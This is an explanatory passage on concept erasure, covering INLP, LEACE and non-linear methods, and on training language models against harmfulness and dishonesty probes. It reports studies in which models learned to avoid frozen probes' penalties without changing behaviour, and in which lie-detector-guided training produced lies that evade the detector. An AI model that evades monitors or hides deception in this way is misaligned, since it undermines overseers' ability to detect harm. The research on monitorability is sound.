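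When the task was predicting sentiment and the attribute to remove was race, the adversary's accuracy soon fell to about chance and stayed there, at 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its representations, with the same architecture and data as the adversary. The new classifier identified race correctly 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% of the time on tweets not used in the adversarial training. The table compares encoders trained without and with an adversary.

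| Task | Attribute | Task accuracy | New classifier's accuracy on the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | race | 67.4% → 64.7% | 64.5% → 56.0% |
| Mention | race | 81.2% → 81.5% | 71.5% → 63.1% |
| Mention | gender | 77.5% → 75.6% | 60.1% → 58.5% |
| Mention | age | 74.7% → 72.5% | 59.4% → 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the race signal in the sentiment encoder. For gender and age, it reduced the signal by only about two points and lowered task accuracy by about as much.

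A likely reason for the adversary's failure is that the encoder changes each time the adversary finds a usable pattern, so the adversary's accuracy can stay at chance while plenty of information remains. A new classifier trained on the finished encoder has a fixed target and enough time to learn it. Overfitting doesn't explain the difference in accuracy, because new classifiers also recovered the attributes from the encoder's own training tweets. Some of the leaked information came from rare words, which probably appeared too seldom for training to neutralise them.

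Strengthening the adversary helped only somewhat. Training against five adversaries at once reduced the new classifier's accuracy on race to 54.8%, with sentiment accuracy at 63.8%. With ten adversaries, or with λ = 5, the model failed to learn the sentiment task. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that researchers should not trust the adversary's own score, and researchers now usually test with a newly trained probe.

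### Projecting out a direction

Another family of methods edits the network's activations without changing its weights. These methods start from linear probes, which predict the attribute by computing a weighted sum of the activations and comparing it with a threshold. A probe's weights form a vector **w**, and its prediction depends only on the component of the activations along **w**. Removing that component from every example makes the probe's prediction the same for all of them.

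*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). The method trains a linear probe to predict the attribute, removes the probe's direction from the representations, and repeats with new probes until they can no longer predict the attribute. One round is seldom enough because several directions may each encode part of the attribute.

In a small example, a network represents four people with two activations each. The two women are at (2, 1) and (0, −1), and the two men are at (0, 1) and (−2, −1). The first activation averages 1 for women and −1 for men, while the second takes the same values in both groups.

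| Person | INLP, one round | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman at (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Woman at (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Man at (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Man at (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The linear probe that separates the groups by the widest margin tests whether the first activation exceeds the second, so **w** points along (1, −1). After INLP removes that direction, all four people's activations lie on a single line, but the women are still further along it on average. A new probe with a threshold at 1 classifies three of the four people correctly. A second round would remove that line's direction too, leaving everyone at (0, 0) and erasing the second activation, which was unrelated to sex.

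*Mean projection* removes the direction that joins the two group averages, here (1, 0), in one step. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues found that on word representations, one projection made gender about as hard for linear probes to detect as 35 rounds of INLP did, and changed the relations between other words less.

### LEACE and the condition of equal means

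Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that if all groups have the same mean representation, no linear probe can do better than a constant guess under any convex loss, including the usual classification losses. Conversely, if for every such loss no linear probe can beat a constant guess, the means must be equal.

One half of the proof assumes that the group means coincide. A linear probe's average output for a group equals its output at the group's mean, so its average output is then the same for every group. With a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the average output, so a probe that always gives that output does at least as well. The other half assumes that the means differ. Tilting a constant probe slightly along the difference then lowers the usual cross-entropy loss, so no constant probe is optimal.

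Many edits make the means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one among all linear maps with an added constant that moves the representations the least in mean squared distance. For an attribute with two values it is

r(**x**) = **x** − **σ** · [ **σ**ᵀ**Σ**⁻¹(**x** − **μ**) ] / [ **σ**ᵀ**Σ**⁻¹**σ** ],

where **μ** is the overall mean, **Σ** the covariance matrix of the activations, and **σ** the list of covariances between each activation and the attribute, coded as 0 or 1. For the four people, **μ** = (0, 0), **σ** = (0.5, 0) and **Σ** has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The formula then subtracts *x*₁ − *x*₂ from the first activation, so (*x*₁, *x*₂) becomes (*x*₂, *x*₂). Both groups end up at the same two points.

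The average squared change is 1 for LEACE and 2 for mean projection. Both keep only the information in the second activation, so a classifier retrained on the edited data could do equally well with either. LEACE also replaces the first activation with the best estimate of it from the second, which is useful if later layers have fixed weights and use the first activation as input.

Removing an attribute does not necessarily hide its ratio in the dataset. LEACE, for example, moves both group means to the overall mean of the data used to fit it. If 70% of those people had been women, with the same group means as before, both would move to 0.7 · (1, 0) + 0.3 · (−1, 0) = (0.4, 0). Someone who knew the original group means could calculate the 70% from that point, although no linear probe could tell who was a woman. Fitting LEACE on a balanced sample would avoid this.

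Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies encoded by BERT, an early language model, with gender as the attribute and profession as the task. After the edit, linear probes predicted gender no better than chance, while accuracy on profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between the sexes in how often the profession classifier correctly identified members of a profession shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the edited representations raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158.

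Part of the explanation may be that LEACE equalises the mean activations of men and women across all professions together, rather than within each one. Suppose that on some activation female nurses and male surgeons are at +1, male nurses and female surgeons are at −1, and the four groups are the same size. The mean is zero for both sexes, so LEACE changes nothing, but anyone who knows a person's profession can read their sex from the activation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) studies such leaks and imposes the equal-means constraint separately within each class of the task. It also examines SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label.

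### Two circles with the same centre

Two groups with the same mean can still differ in other ways. Suppose one group lies evenly around a circle of radius 1 and the other around a circle of radius 3, both centred on (0, 0). The means coincide, so **σ** is zero and LEACE removes nothing. A linear probe trained in the usual way learns to give the same output for every input, but a probe that can square its inputs separates the groups perfectly by checking whether *x*₁² + *x*₂² exceeds 4.

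A linear probe can still do better than chance here if it is judged by accuracy. The rule "outer circle if *x*₁ is greater than 1" correctly classifies every point on the inner circle and about 39% of those on the outer one, or roughly 70% overall. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns convex losses rather than accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks examples.

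Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical method can hide an attribute from every non-linear probe without damaging the rest of the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the attribute could be encrypted in the representation, and finding it to remove it would be as hard as breaking the encryption.

### Why a probe's accuracy is a poor guide

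INLP and adversarial training both use a probe to identify what to remove. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed that when the attribute and the task label are correlated, the probe may use task features even if the attribute's own features would give 100% accuracy, because the extra features widen its margin. In the example of the four people, the INLP probe likewise used the second activation, which was unrelated to sex. Removing such a probe's direction mixes or deletes information needed for the task.

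In tests, INLP lowered the accuracy of classifiers that did not use the attribute at all, though a good method would have left their predictions unchanged. One classifier detected number words in a sentence, and INLP was used to remove sentence length. The classifier's accuracy eventually fell to 50%, or chance, at every level of correlation between the label and sentence length. A classifier for contradictions between sentences also fell to chance whenever its label was correlated with the attribute, the presence of negations such as "never". On two Twitter tasks, accuracy dropped below 60% under the same condition. The task classifiers' weights stayed fixed, so some of the loss may have occurred because they were not trained on the altered representations.

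Stopping INLP early was not safe either. In one run on number words, INLP had already made the classifier depend on sentence length by the time the classifier's accuracy began to drop. Changing the length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

Probe accuracy is also misleading as a final test. If the task label agrees with the attribute 80% of the time, a probe can reach 80% accuracy from task features alone, even when every feature caused by the attribute is gone. It may reach the same accuracy when some of those features remain. Kumar and colleagues saw this in adversarial training on the contradiction task, where the probe's accuracy levelled off at the correlation between label and attribute while the classifier still depended on negation.

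They therefore propose testing the task classifier on examples that break the correlation, such as contradictions without a negation. Their *spuriousness score* is

ψ = | 1 − accuracy on these examples / accuracy of a clean classifier on them |,

where the clean classifier comes from data in which the attribute never varies. If a classifier gets 60% of them right and a clean one gets 80%, ψ is 0.25. This measures whether a classifier uses the attribute. It doesn't tell a privacy-minded owner whether somebody else could still extract it, and for that purpose new probes remain necessary. When the attribute and the task are correlated, however, pushing those probes all the way to chance also removes some of what the task needs.

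### Making probes for a whole task fail

EncoderLock, by Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Probe-Me-Not*, extends adversarial training from an attribute to an entire prohibited task. A company offers an image encoder as a service. Customers send pictures, receive representations and train their own classifiers on them, and the company wants this to fail for, say, military vehicles. The encoder's weights change in rounds:

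1. For each weight, divide the size of the gradient of the prohibited task's loss by that of the authorised task's loss. Select the weights with the highest ratios, typically 100 per round. These affect the prohibited task a lot and the authorised one little.
2. Adjust the selected weights to reduce the loss L_S + log(1 + α · L_S/L_T), where L_S is the loss on the authorised task, L_T the loss on the prohibited one, and α is usually 1,000.
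3. Train a new probe for the prohibited task from random weights, and stop if its accuracy is low enough.

If L_S is 0.02 and L_T is 0.1, the logarithm is log 201, or 5.3. If L_T rises to 2.3, about the loss from guessing among ten classes, the logarithm falls to 2.3. Further increases in L_T lower the logarithm by less and less, so the penalty doesn't overwhelm the authorised task, as it could if L_T were simply subtracted.

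In one test, the authorised task was MNIST and the prohibited one was USPS, another set of handwritten digits. Changing less than 0.1% of the weights reduced accuracy from 99.53% to 99.32% on MNIST and from 96.35% to 8.47% on USPS. Sixteen probes of different depths and widths reached at most 17.89% accuracy on USPS.

Twelve of those sixteen probes scored exactly 17.89%, which suggests that they predicted the same digit for every image. This can happen when the representation contains no usable information, or when its scale or shape prevents the standard training procedure from working. An attacker might do better by first rescaling the representations or by comparing them with labelled neighbours. Ding and colleagues varied the probes' architecture and the amount of training data but don't report such attacks.

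The protection is weaker when the authorised and blocked tasks are similar. An encoder authorised for synthetic digits still allowed 41% accuracy on photographed house numbers, down from 90%. Blocking a task also reduces performance on related tasks. Blocking the classification of military vehicles lowered accuracy on that task from 60.55% to 11.48% and on the authorised task from 96.59% to 94.17%. It also reduced performance on a harmless task, classifying weapons in a video game, more than on classifying cars or animals.

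EncoderLock also protects less than attribute removal is meant to. It assumes an attacker who already has the pictures and could train a network on them from scratch, so it only keeps the attacker from benefiting from the company's encoder. It also assumes the attacker cannot change the encoder, including by fine-tuning.

### Non-linear erasure in 2025 and 2026

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) still described hiding an attribute from non-linear probes as a largely open problem. Earlier attempts often passed the activations through a fixed non-linear function, called a kernel, and then erased the attribute linearly. This stops linear probes that use the same kernel, but other probes can still find the attribute.

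Obliviator, by Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, penalises statistical dependence directly. Its measure is the *Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), estimated from *n* examples as

HSIC = trace(**KHLH**)/*n*².

**K** contains the similarity between each pair of examples' representations, **L** contains the similarity between their attribute values, and **H** subtracts the averages. The value is high when examples with similar representations tend to share the attribute. With suitable kernels and unlimited data, it is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent, in which case no probe of any kind can predict the attribute better than chance. Obliviator lowers this value over several rounds while keeping the representation dependent on the original activations and, if available,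 the task labels.

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) also uses probes, but restricts the direction and size of each edit. The method trains a small neural network as a probe to predict the attribute, then computes how each example's activations would have to change to make the probe predict wrongly. It keeps only the part of that change along directions in which similar, unedited examples differ from one another, and moves the activations a small distance that way. It repeats these edits, retraining the probe every eight rounds. The restriction is meant to avoid activations that no real text would produce. The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes up to two directions in which the groups' spreads differ most. In the two-circle example, this would remove the difference between the groups, but it would also remove all other information because there are only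 two activations.

They tested it on 13 language models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, removing gender, the safety of a response, or *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user. For each they also measured a control, such as profession for gender, and set a fixed limit on how many percentage points it could lose. The table shows how much more accurate a new non-linear probe is than always guessing the most common class. The numbers in brackets show how many of the 39 settings stayed within the limit. IGBP, from *Shielded Representations* (2023), is like INLP but uses a neural probe's gradients.

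| Method | Control loses at most 1 point | Control loses at most 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.7 (39) |
| IGBP | 9.5 (37) | 9.4 (38) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (38) |

LEACE did badly because most of these attributes have a non-linear trace, as the circles do. The exception was sycophancy, which linear methods already removed. Gender was the hardest to remove. At the five-point limit, MANCE++ reduced the probe's accuracy to chance on 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator did so on none.

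Three features of the test make these results look better. For methods that work in steps, Avitan and colleagues report whichever step within the limit brought the probe closest to chance on the test data. With 2,400 test examples, accuracy varies by about a point through luck, so picking the best of many steps makes the removal look more complete than it is. The probe was also small, with 128 hidden units and at most 200 training steps. Finally, the averages leave out settings where a method broke the limit. The paper has inconsistent counts of these settings for Obliviator, which stayed within the one-point limit in all 39 settings according to one table but in only 13 according to another. The ranking of methods is probably right, but a score of 0.0 doesn't mean the attribute was completely removed.

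Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The encoder *e* sees the activations **x**, while the decoder *d* receives the encoder's output together with the attribute *c*. The loss is

‖**x** − *d*(*e*(**x**), *c*)‖² + λ · HSIC(*e*(**x**), *c*).

Because the decoder receives the attribute as an input, the encoder can leave it out and the decoder can still reconstruct the original perfectly. In the example of the circles, the encoder could output only each point's angle, and the decoder would multiply by 1 or 3 according to the group. Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the encoder's output is completely independent of the attribute, no probe can recover the attribute from that output and all other information is preserved. The proof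 assumes that this other information is itself independent of the attribute, which isn't true of gender and profession, and training may not achieve either condition.

After the new method erased gender from BERT's encodings of the biographies, a new classifier identified gender about 56% of the time, roughly chance, and profession accuracy was about 74%. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator's profession accuracy was 56%, or 61% when it had the profession labels. On the larger DeepSeek-7B, the new method had a profession accuracy of 76% at a gender accuracy of 57%, compared with a profession accuracy of 50% to 70% for Obliviator. On a small LLaMA model, the new method's profession accuracy was 81%, but gender accuracy was still about 63%, so more gender information remained. The new method was not compared with MANCE.

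### Returning the edited activations to the model

Most of these experiments extract activations from a language model and pass them to a separate classifier. Suppressing an attribute inside the model is harder because later layers continue to process the edited activations. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) applied LEACE after the first block of a network that processes astronomical data. The R² of a linear probe predicting an object's spatial extent fell from 0.903 to almost exactly zero. After one more attention step, the property was nearly as readable as it would have been without the edit. The information had remained in a form that a linear probe could not use, and the next layer converted it back. Predictions of another property, the object's redshift, became worse and only partly recovered.

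Belrose and colleagues remove an attribute from a whole network through *concept scrubbing*, which applies a LEACE erasure map at every layer. They fit the maps in order, from the first layer to the last, because each edit changes what the later layers receive. They removed parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from language models. The prediction loss of LLaMA-7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing equally many random directions left it at 0.69. In Pythia-12B it rose from 0.62 to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 from guessing words by their frequency alone. Grammar is about as central to predicting text as any attribute could be, so these results are a poor guide to how much the loss would rise if an author's gender were removed.

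The autoencoder can edit the activations a model uses to choose its next word. Decoding with a different value of the attribute produces activations for the same text as if it had that value. Simai and colleagues used this method to change Qwen2.5-7B's final activations from "toxic" to "non-toxic" while it continued prompts from a standard toxicity test. A toxicity score for its text fell from 0.163 to 0.074, and perplexity, which increases as text becomes less predictable to the original model, rose from 3.44 to 3.81. A stronger edit lowered toxicity to 0.018 but raised perplexity to 6.86. These figures measure only the model's text, so they don't show whether a probe could still detect toxicity in its activations.

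Adding a step that edits activations gives little protection if the owner publishes the model. The layers before the edit still compute the original activations, and anyone with the weights can read them or delete the added step. Adversarial training and EncoderLock instead change the encoder's weights. Unlearning methods for language models also change weights, and *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) calls these methods "concept erasure" too.

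## Does training against a probe remove a property or only hide it from that probe?

A bank that trains a model to hide its applicants' sex wants every probe to fail afterwards, including newly trained ones. Developers of language models also train against probes, but usually to stop a model from giving harmful or dishonest answers. They still want a newly trained probe to detect harm and dishonesty so that they can keep checking the model.

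Results in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) suggest that a probe-based penalty can change a model's answers a great deal while removing very little information from its activations.

### A penalty on the probe's score

Each token (a word or part of a word) in the model's answer has a probe score

z(**h**) = **w** · φ(**h**) + *b*,

where **h** is the activation at that token and a positive score means "harmful" or "dishonest". The *linear probe* uses the activations as they are, so φ(**h**) = **h**. The *16-facet detector* passes them through an extra ReLU layer, applies 16 probes to the result and flags the token if any of the 16 scores is positive. The outputs of the ReLU layer therefore count as harmless only inside a region bounded by up to 16 flat faces. In terms of the activations themselves, the boundary is curved.

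At each step the model answers 16 prompts, half of them harmful, and training lowers the loss

L(θ) = (1/|T|) Σₜ Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(**h**ₜ)) + β · KL(p_base ‖ p_θ),

where T is the set of tokens in the answers and *k* runs over the probes. The part before the plus sign is a *hinge penalty*. A token that scores 0.8 adds 1.8 to the sum, one that scores −0.4 adds 0.6, and one at −1 or below adds nothing.

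The *KL divergence* takes the place of a task loss. It measures how far the trained model's word probabilities have moved from the original model's, here on ordinary, harmless exchanges. If the original model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the trained model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.19. The harmfulness experiments used a β of 4 for one model and 16 for the other, so this change would add 0.77 or 3.1 to the loss. Unlike the suppression weight λ, β multiplies the term that protects task performance, so a larger β means weaker suppression.

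A *frozen* probe keeps its initial weights throughout. A *continuously updated* probe is trained further after every change to the model, so that it fits the model's current activations. For harmfulness, each update uses the same 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from an existing dataset.

### Frozen and updated probes compared

The harmfulness experiments used two small models that comply with most harmful requests. The researchers had removed Llama 3 8B's tendency to refuse, and Mistral 7B's developers had not trained it to refuse. Another language model scored the answers on the StrongREJECT scale, from 0 for no help with the harmful request to 1 for full help.

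With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero but the average harmfulness score on 100 test prompts stayed above 0.40, so a model can learn to avoid a probe's penalty without changing its behaviour. With updated probes, harmful compliance fell steeply. The table gives average scores on 40 other harmful prompts that were not used to choose which version of each model to test. "Retrained" means the researchers discarded the probe after each step and trained a new one from scratch.

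| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Frozen 16-facet detector | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Updated 16-facet detector | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Retrained linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Retrained 16-facet detector | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Keeping the probe current matters more than its shape. The 16-facet detector did better than the linear probe when the researchers updated both, but on Llama it did worse when they retrained both. In a separate Mistral comparison, detectors with 1 to 64 facets reached similar combinations of harmfulness and task performance.

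For honesty, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before it answers, and tested it on 100 prompts from the MASK benchmark, which compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to plain questions. When asked plainly, the original Qwen answered that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had existed, but when a user demanded an article proving the opposite, it generated false claims about whistleblowers and suppressed records. After training, it responded that the fossil evidence was overwhelming.

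The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with the linear probe, 0.70 with the 16-facet detector and 0.75 with a 16-facet detector that had no ReLU layer. These figures are probably a little high, because the researchers used the same 100 prompts to pick the most honest of up to 30 saved versions and to score it. With 100 prompts, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about five points, so the increase to 0.75 is too large to be only luck, but the ranking of the three detectors is uncertain. All the honesty results come from updated probes, so they don't show whether a frozen one would have failed here too.

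### What replaced the harmful answers

The models in these comparisons kept at least 95% of their original performance, averaged over tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. In this average, a gain on one test can offset a loss on another. On Llama with the updated 16-facet detector, the instruction-following score fell from 0.58 to 0.51 while the mathematics score rose from 0.50 to 0.56. Each test had only 100 questions, so differences of this size could be chance, and a real loss of a few points would be hard to detect.

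None of the three tests measures how the model answers a harmful request. Plain refusals, which a well-trained assistant would normally give, made up at most 1% of answers from the selected models with updated probes. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, Llama explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked like compliance but contained placeholders or code that could not work. A large share, especially from Mistral, was disrupted text, such as one sentence repeated or a list of numbers with nothing after them.

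Such text gets a good harmfulness score because it doesn't help anyone do harm. The loss only pushes activations to the harmless side of the probe, so it doesn't train the model to explain itself or even to write sensibly in these cases. The honesty experiments did not have this problem, and Qwen's answers stayed coherent and relevant.

The damage is most likely to spread to harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. When the researchers asked the models 250 such questions, the models refused no more than 6%. But the test sorts answers only into compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. These models usually fail by producing broken text, which the test has no category for, so the low refusal rate is only limited reassurance.

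### Why the concept stays readable

The researchers then trained new linear probes on the finished models and measured their AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. For harmfulness, it was between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before. These figures are for the best layer of each model, but probes could still detect harmfulness at almost every layer. Some later layers became harder to read only when the researchers retrained the probe from scratch at each step.

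By the bank's standard, the method hid almost nothing because of its loss. Adversarial attribute removal rewards the encoder when the adversary cannot tell two groups apart. The hinge penalty instead treats every token the model writes the same way, without comparing groups, and reaches zero once all of them score −1 or less.

Suppose a probe gives harmful text an average score of 2 and harmless text −2, and training lowers these averages to −2 and −6. Neither average now incurs a penalty, but the gap is still 4, so a new probe can separate the two kinds of text by moving its threshold to −4. In the frozen-probe experiments, both averages fell together and the two kinds of text remained separable. This fits the theorem behind LEACE, which ties linear readability to the difference between the group means, because moving both means by the same amount leaves that difference unchanged.

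An updated probe resets its threshold after each step, so shifting all activations together lowers the penalty only briefly. The model can still lower the penalty by writing text whose activations fall among those of the harmless examples, and it can do this without losing the distinction between harmful and harmless text. Losing the distinction would raise the penalty. If harmful and harmless text produced identical activations, a refitted linear probe could do no better than score everything around 0, and each token would then add about 1 to the penalty instead of 0. The optimiser does not account for the next refit, so the objective doesn't actively preserve the distinction, but erasing it brings no lasting benefit either.

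To remove information, a penalty must grow with how well a probe can distinguish the groups, as HSIC does. A penalty that grows with the probe's score instead changes which activations the model produces when it generates text. The two penalties are easy to confuse because both use a probe and can reach zero.

Readability is also a poor guide to behaviour. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 138 versions of eight chat models fine-tuned on ordinary data such as word problems and general instructions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least ten percentage points. Probes trained on the original models still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at the request's last token without retraining, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of the harmful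 ones. According to Cao and colleagues, such a probe shows what information a model's states carry, but not whether the model uses it. Harmfulness stayed readable both in these more compliant models and in the Zurich and Tübingen models, which had become less compliant.

The answer can depend on which token position the probe reads. At the last token before the reply begins, the same probes, with their original thresholds, missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models with weakened refusals, which had not been trained against a probe. The probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones with an AUROC of at least 0.981, so most of the loss came from scores shifting across the fixed threshold.

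Frozen probes also become outdated during reinforcement learning. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 while a model trained on a coding reward, but the score of a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792. A drop in a frozen probe's score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to hide something, unless the drop is smaller in an otherwise identical run without the penalty.

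Further fine-tuning gives more direct evidence that the harmful behaviour could still be recovered. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers fine-tuned their Llama models on 400 harmless conversations. The harmfulness score of the model trained against the updated 16-facet detector rose from 0.09 to 0.83, about its level before any probe training. The score of the standard Llama 3 8B, which had its developers' own safety training, rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the probe training was a small update that further training easily overrides. When at least a fifth of the conversations were harmful, the standard model also became unsafe.

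### A toxicity probe in the loss and in the labels

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used the simplest form of the penalty. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, on toxic internet comments with the loss L_LM + λ · p(**h**), where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting text and p(**h**) is a frozen probe's estimate of the probability of toxicity. Someone training a model on unfiltered social media might want this so that the model learns from the content without picking up the tone.

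The penalty had little effect. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, and the penalty reduced this to 35%, a difference of three replies on 100 test prompts. Raising λ from 1 to 1,000 did not help consistently. When the scores of ten probes were averaged, toxicity was 36%, 42%, 39% and 38% at the four values of λ tested. Perplexity barely changed, as expected given how little the penalty changed the model. A retrained probe detected toxicity with an AUROC of 0.973, compared with 0.958 after ordinary fine-tuning.

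Wehner and Fritz also used the probe to label data for DPO, the preference method described earlier. They generated five replies to each prompt with the original model, then used the probe's scores to choose the least toxic as the preferred reply and the most toxic as the rejected one. Toxicity fell from 23% to 14% with these labels, and to 11% with labels from a text classifier. Probes retrained after DPO reached an AUROC of 0.926 with probe labels and 0.770 with classifier labels.

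Wehner and Fritz did not expect this result. They suggest that preference learning on probe labels rewards a model for keeping the features the probe uses. That is possible, but they ran each experiment once and call the results noisy. A model that rarely writes toxic text also produces few toxic examples for measuring AUROC. If they measured AUROC on the same 100 prompts, the classifier-trained model would have produced only about 11 toxic examples.

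They also compared ten toxicity probes trained on different samples from the same unchanged model. The probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, which corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers found that their updated probes turned by up to 90 degrees during training, and interpreted this as a sign that the concept's direction had moved. Some of that turn may have occurred only because many different directions can separate the same two groups.

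### Lie detectors and honest answers

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied when using a lie detector in the labelling step makes a model honest. They built 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question, and trained a linear detector on 5% of them. The labels for the rest simulated a careless reviewer who prefers a pleasing lie unless the detector flags it. An undetected lie scored 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, so an undetected lie was preferred to the truth about 73% of the time.

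How often the model lied after training depended heavily on the share of lies the detector caught. With GRPO, which trains a model on answers it generates itself, the model lied in 8% of its answers when the detector used in training caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when the detector caught 57%. The change came at a detection rate of around 70%, when about seven in ten pairs still had the truthful answer labelled as better. The model had therefore learned more than the average preference in the labels and was producing mainly the kind of lie that the detector missed. With DPO, which trains on a fixed set of answers, the lying rate stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

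A stronger KL penalty also reduced deception. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to roughly 90% undetected lies, and strengthening it brought deception down towards zero. The dataset doesn't measure how useful an honest answer is, so the experiment doesn't show how this affected task performance.

Cundy and Gleave always applied the detector to the activations of the original model, so training could change the text but not how that model represented it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether training erases deception from the trained model's own activations. The text did retain some information about deception, since many of the undetected lies still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but produced more false alarms.

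GRPO and probe-guided fine-tuning both train on answers the model has just written, which Cundy and Gleave found riskier than training on a fixed set. Updating the probe may offset this risk by keeping its detection rate high as the model changes, which would help explain why the updated probes succeeded. No experiment has yet varied both the detection rate and whether the probe is updated.

### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

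In March 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz named training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes the argument that developers should train only on a model's final output. They need interpretability tools to detect misbehavior, and a model trained on those tools' results will learn to defeat them. The developers would then be unable to see the model's reasoning when they most need to.

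Byrnes agrees that training language models against an interpretability tool in the straightforward way is almost certainly a bad idea. He defends an exception for a hypothetical system that, unlike a language model, stores beliefs and desires separately, as he thinks the brain does. The tool would read the beliefs, but its output would be used to update only the desires, so training would not directly alter what the tool reads.

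The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argued in February 2026 that training against probes deserves research, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* agrees. Defenders of this research point out that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour. Whether internal measurements are worse proxies than outputs is an empirical question. Some properties, such as whether a model behaved well only because it was being observed, may also be easier to specify with internal measurements.

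*Intentional design*, an essay from Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, proposes using them to steer what a model learns from its data. In July 2026 the company announced a training platform and showed it using probes as rewards, which revived the criticism. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a post from that month, replies that training on one monitoring method can be a reasonable trade if others remain, and that the danger is in training on every reliable method.

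The 2026 experiments count against the strongest version of Mowshowitz's claim, since new probes still worked after training against a probe. They do less to address the worry behind it, because training a new probe requires examples correctly labelled as harmful or dishonest. Such labels are easy to get for toxic comments and instructed lies, but a developer who fears that a model is deceiving everyone cannot easily collect them.

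A probe can also work on some lies and not on others. Probes trained on instructed lies detected lies in a separate deception game almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 both before and after the honesty training. On MASK, they reached only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 after. The training hardly weakened these probes, but they were already poor at detecting lies on MASK. To find out whether the model had become honest, a developer would still have needed a separate test, such as MASK's comparison of answers with and without pressure.

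## How do unlearning losses suppress knowledge in a language model?

Unlearning fine-tunes a language model to suppress specific knowledge, such as a private person's biography or how to make a virus more transmissible. Retraining the model without the texts that contain this knowledge, called the forget set, would remove it but is usually too expensive. An unlearning loss has one term that penalises knowledge of the forget set and usually another that protects the rest of the model's knowledge.

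To make a model forget a body of knowledge, its owner can directly penalise the texts in a forget set. Hiding a dataset ratio is a different task, because no single text in a hospital's records contains the fact that 70% of the patients were women. The owner has to change the traces of that proportion while keeping what the model learned about women and men. Perfectly unlearning half the women's records would have the same effect as resampling, and the model would appear to have been trained on records that were 54% women. The losses below are much cruder than perfect unlearning. They make chosen texts improbable or scramble the model's activations on them, which could harm its answers about women and leave a new trace.

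### Two benchmarks from 2024

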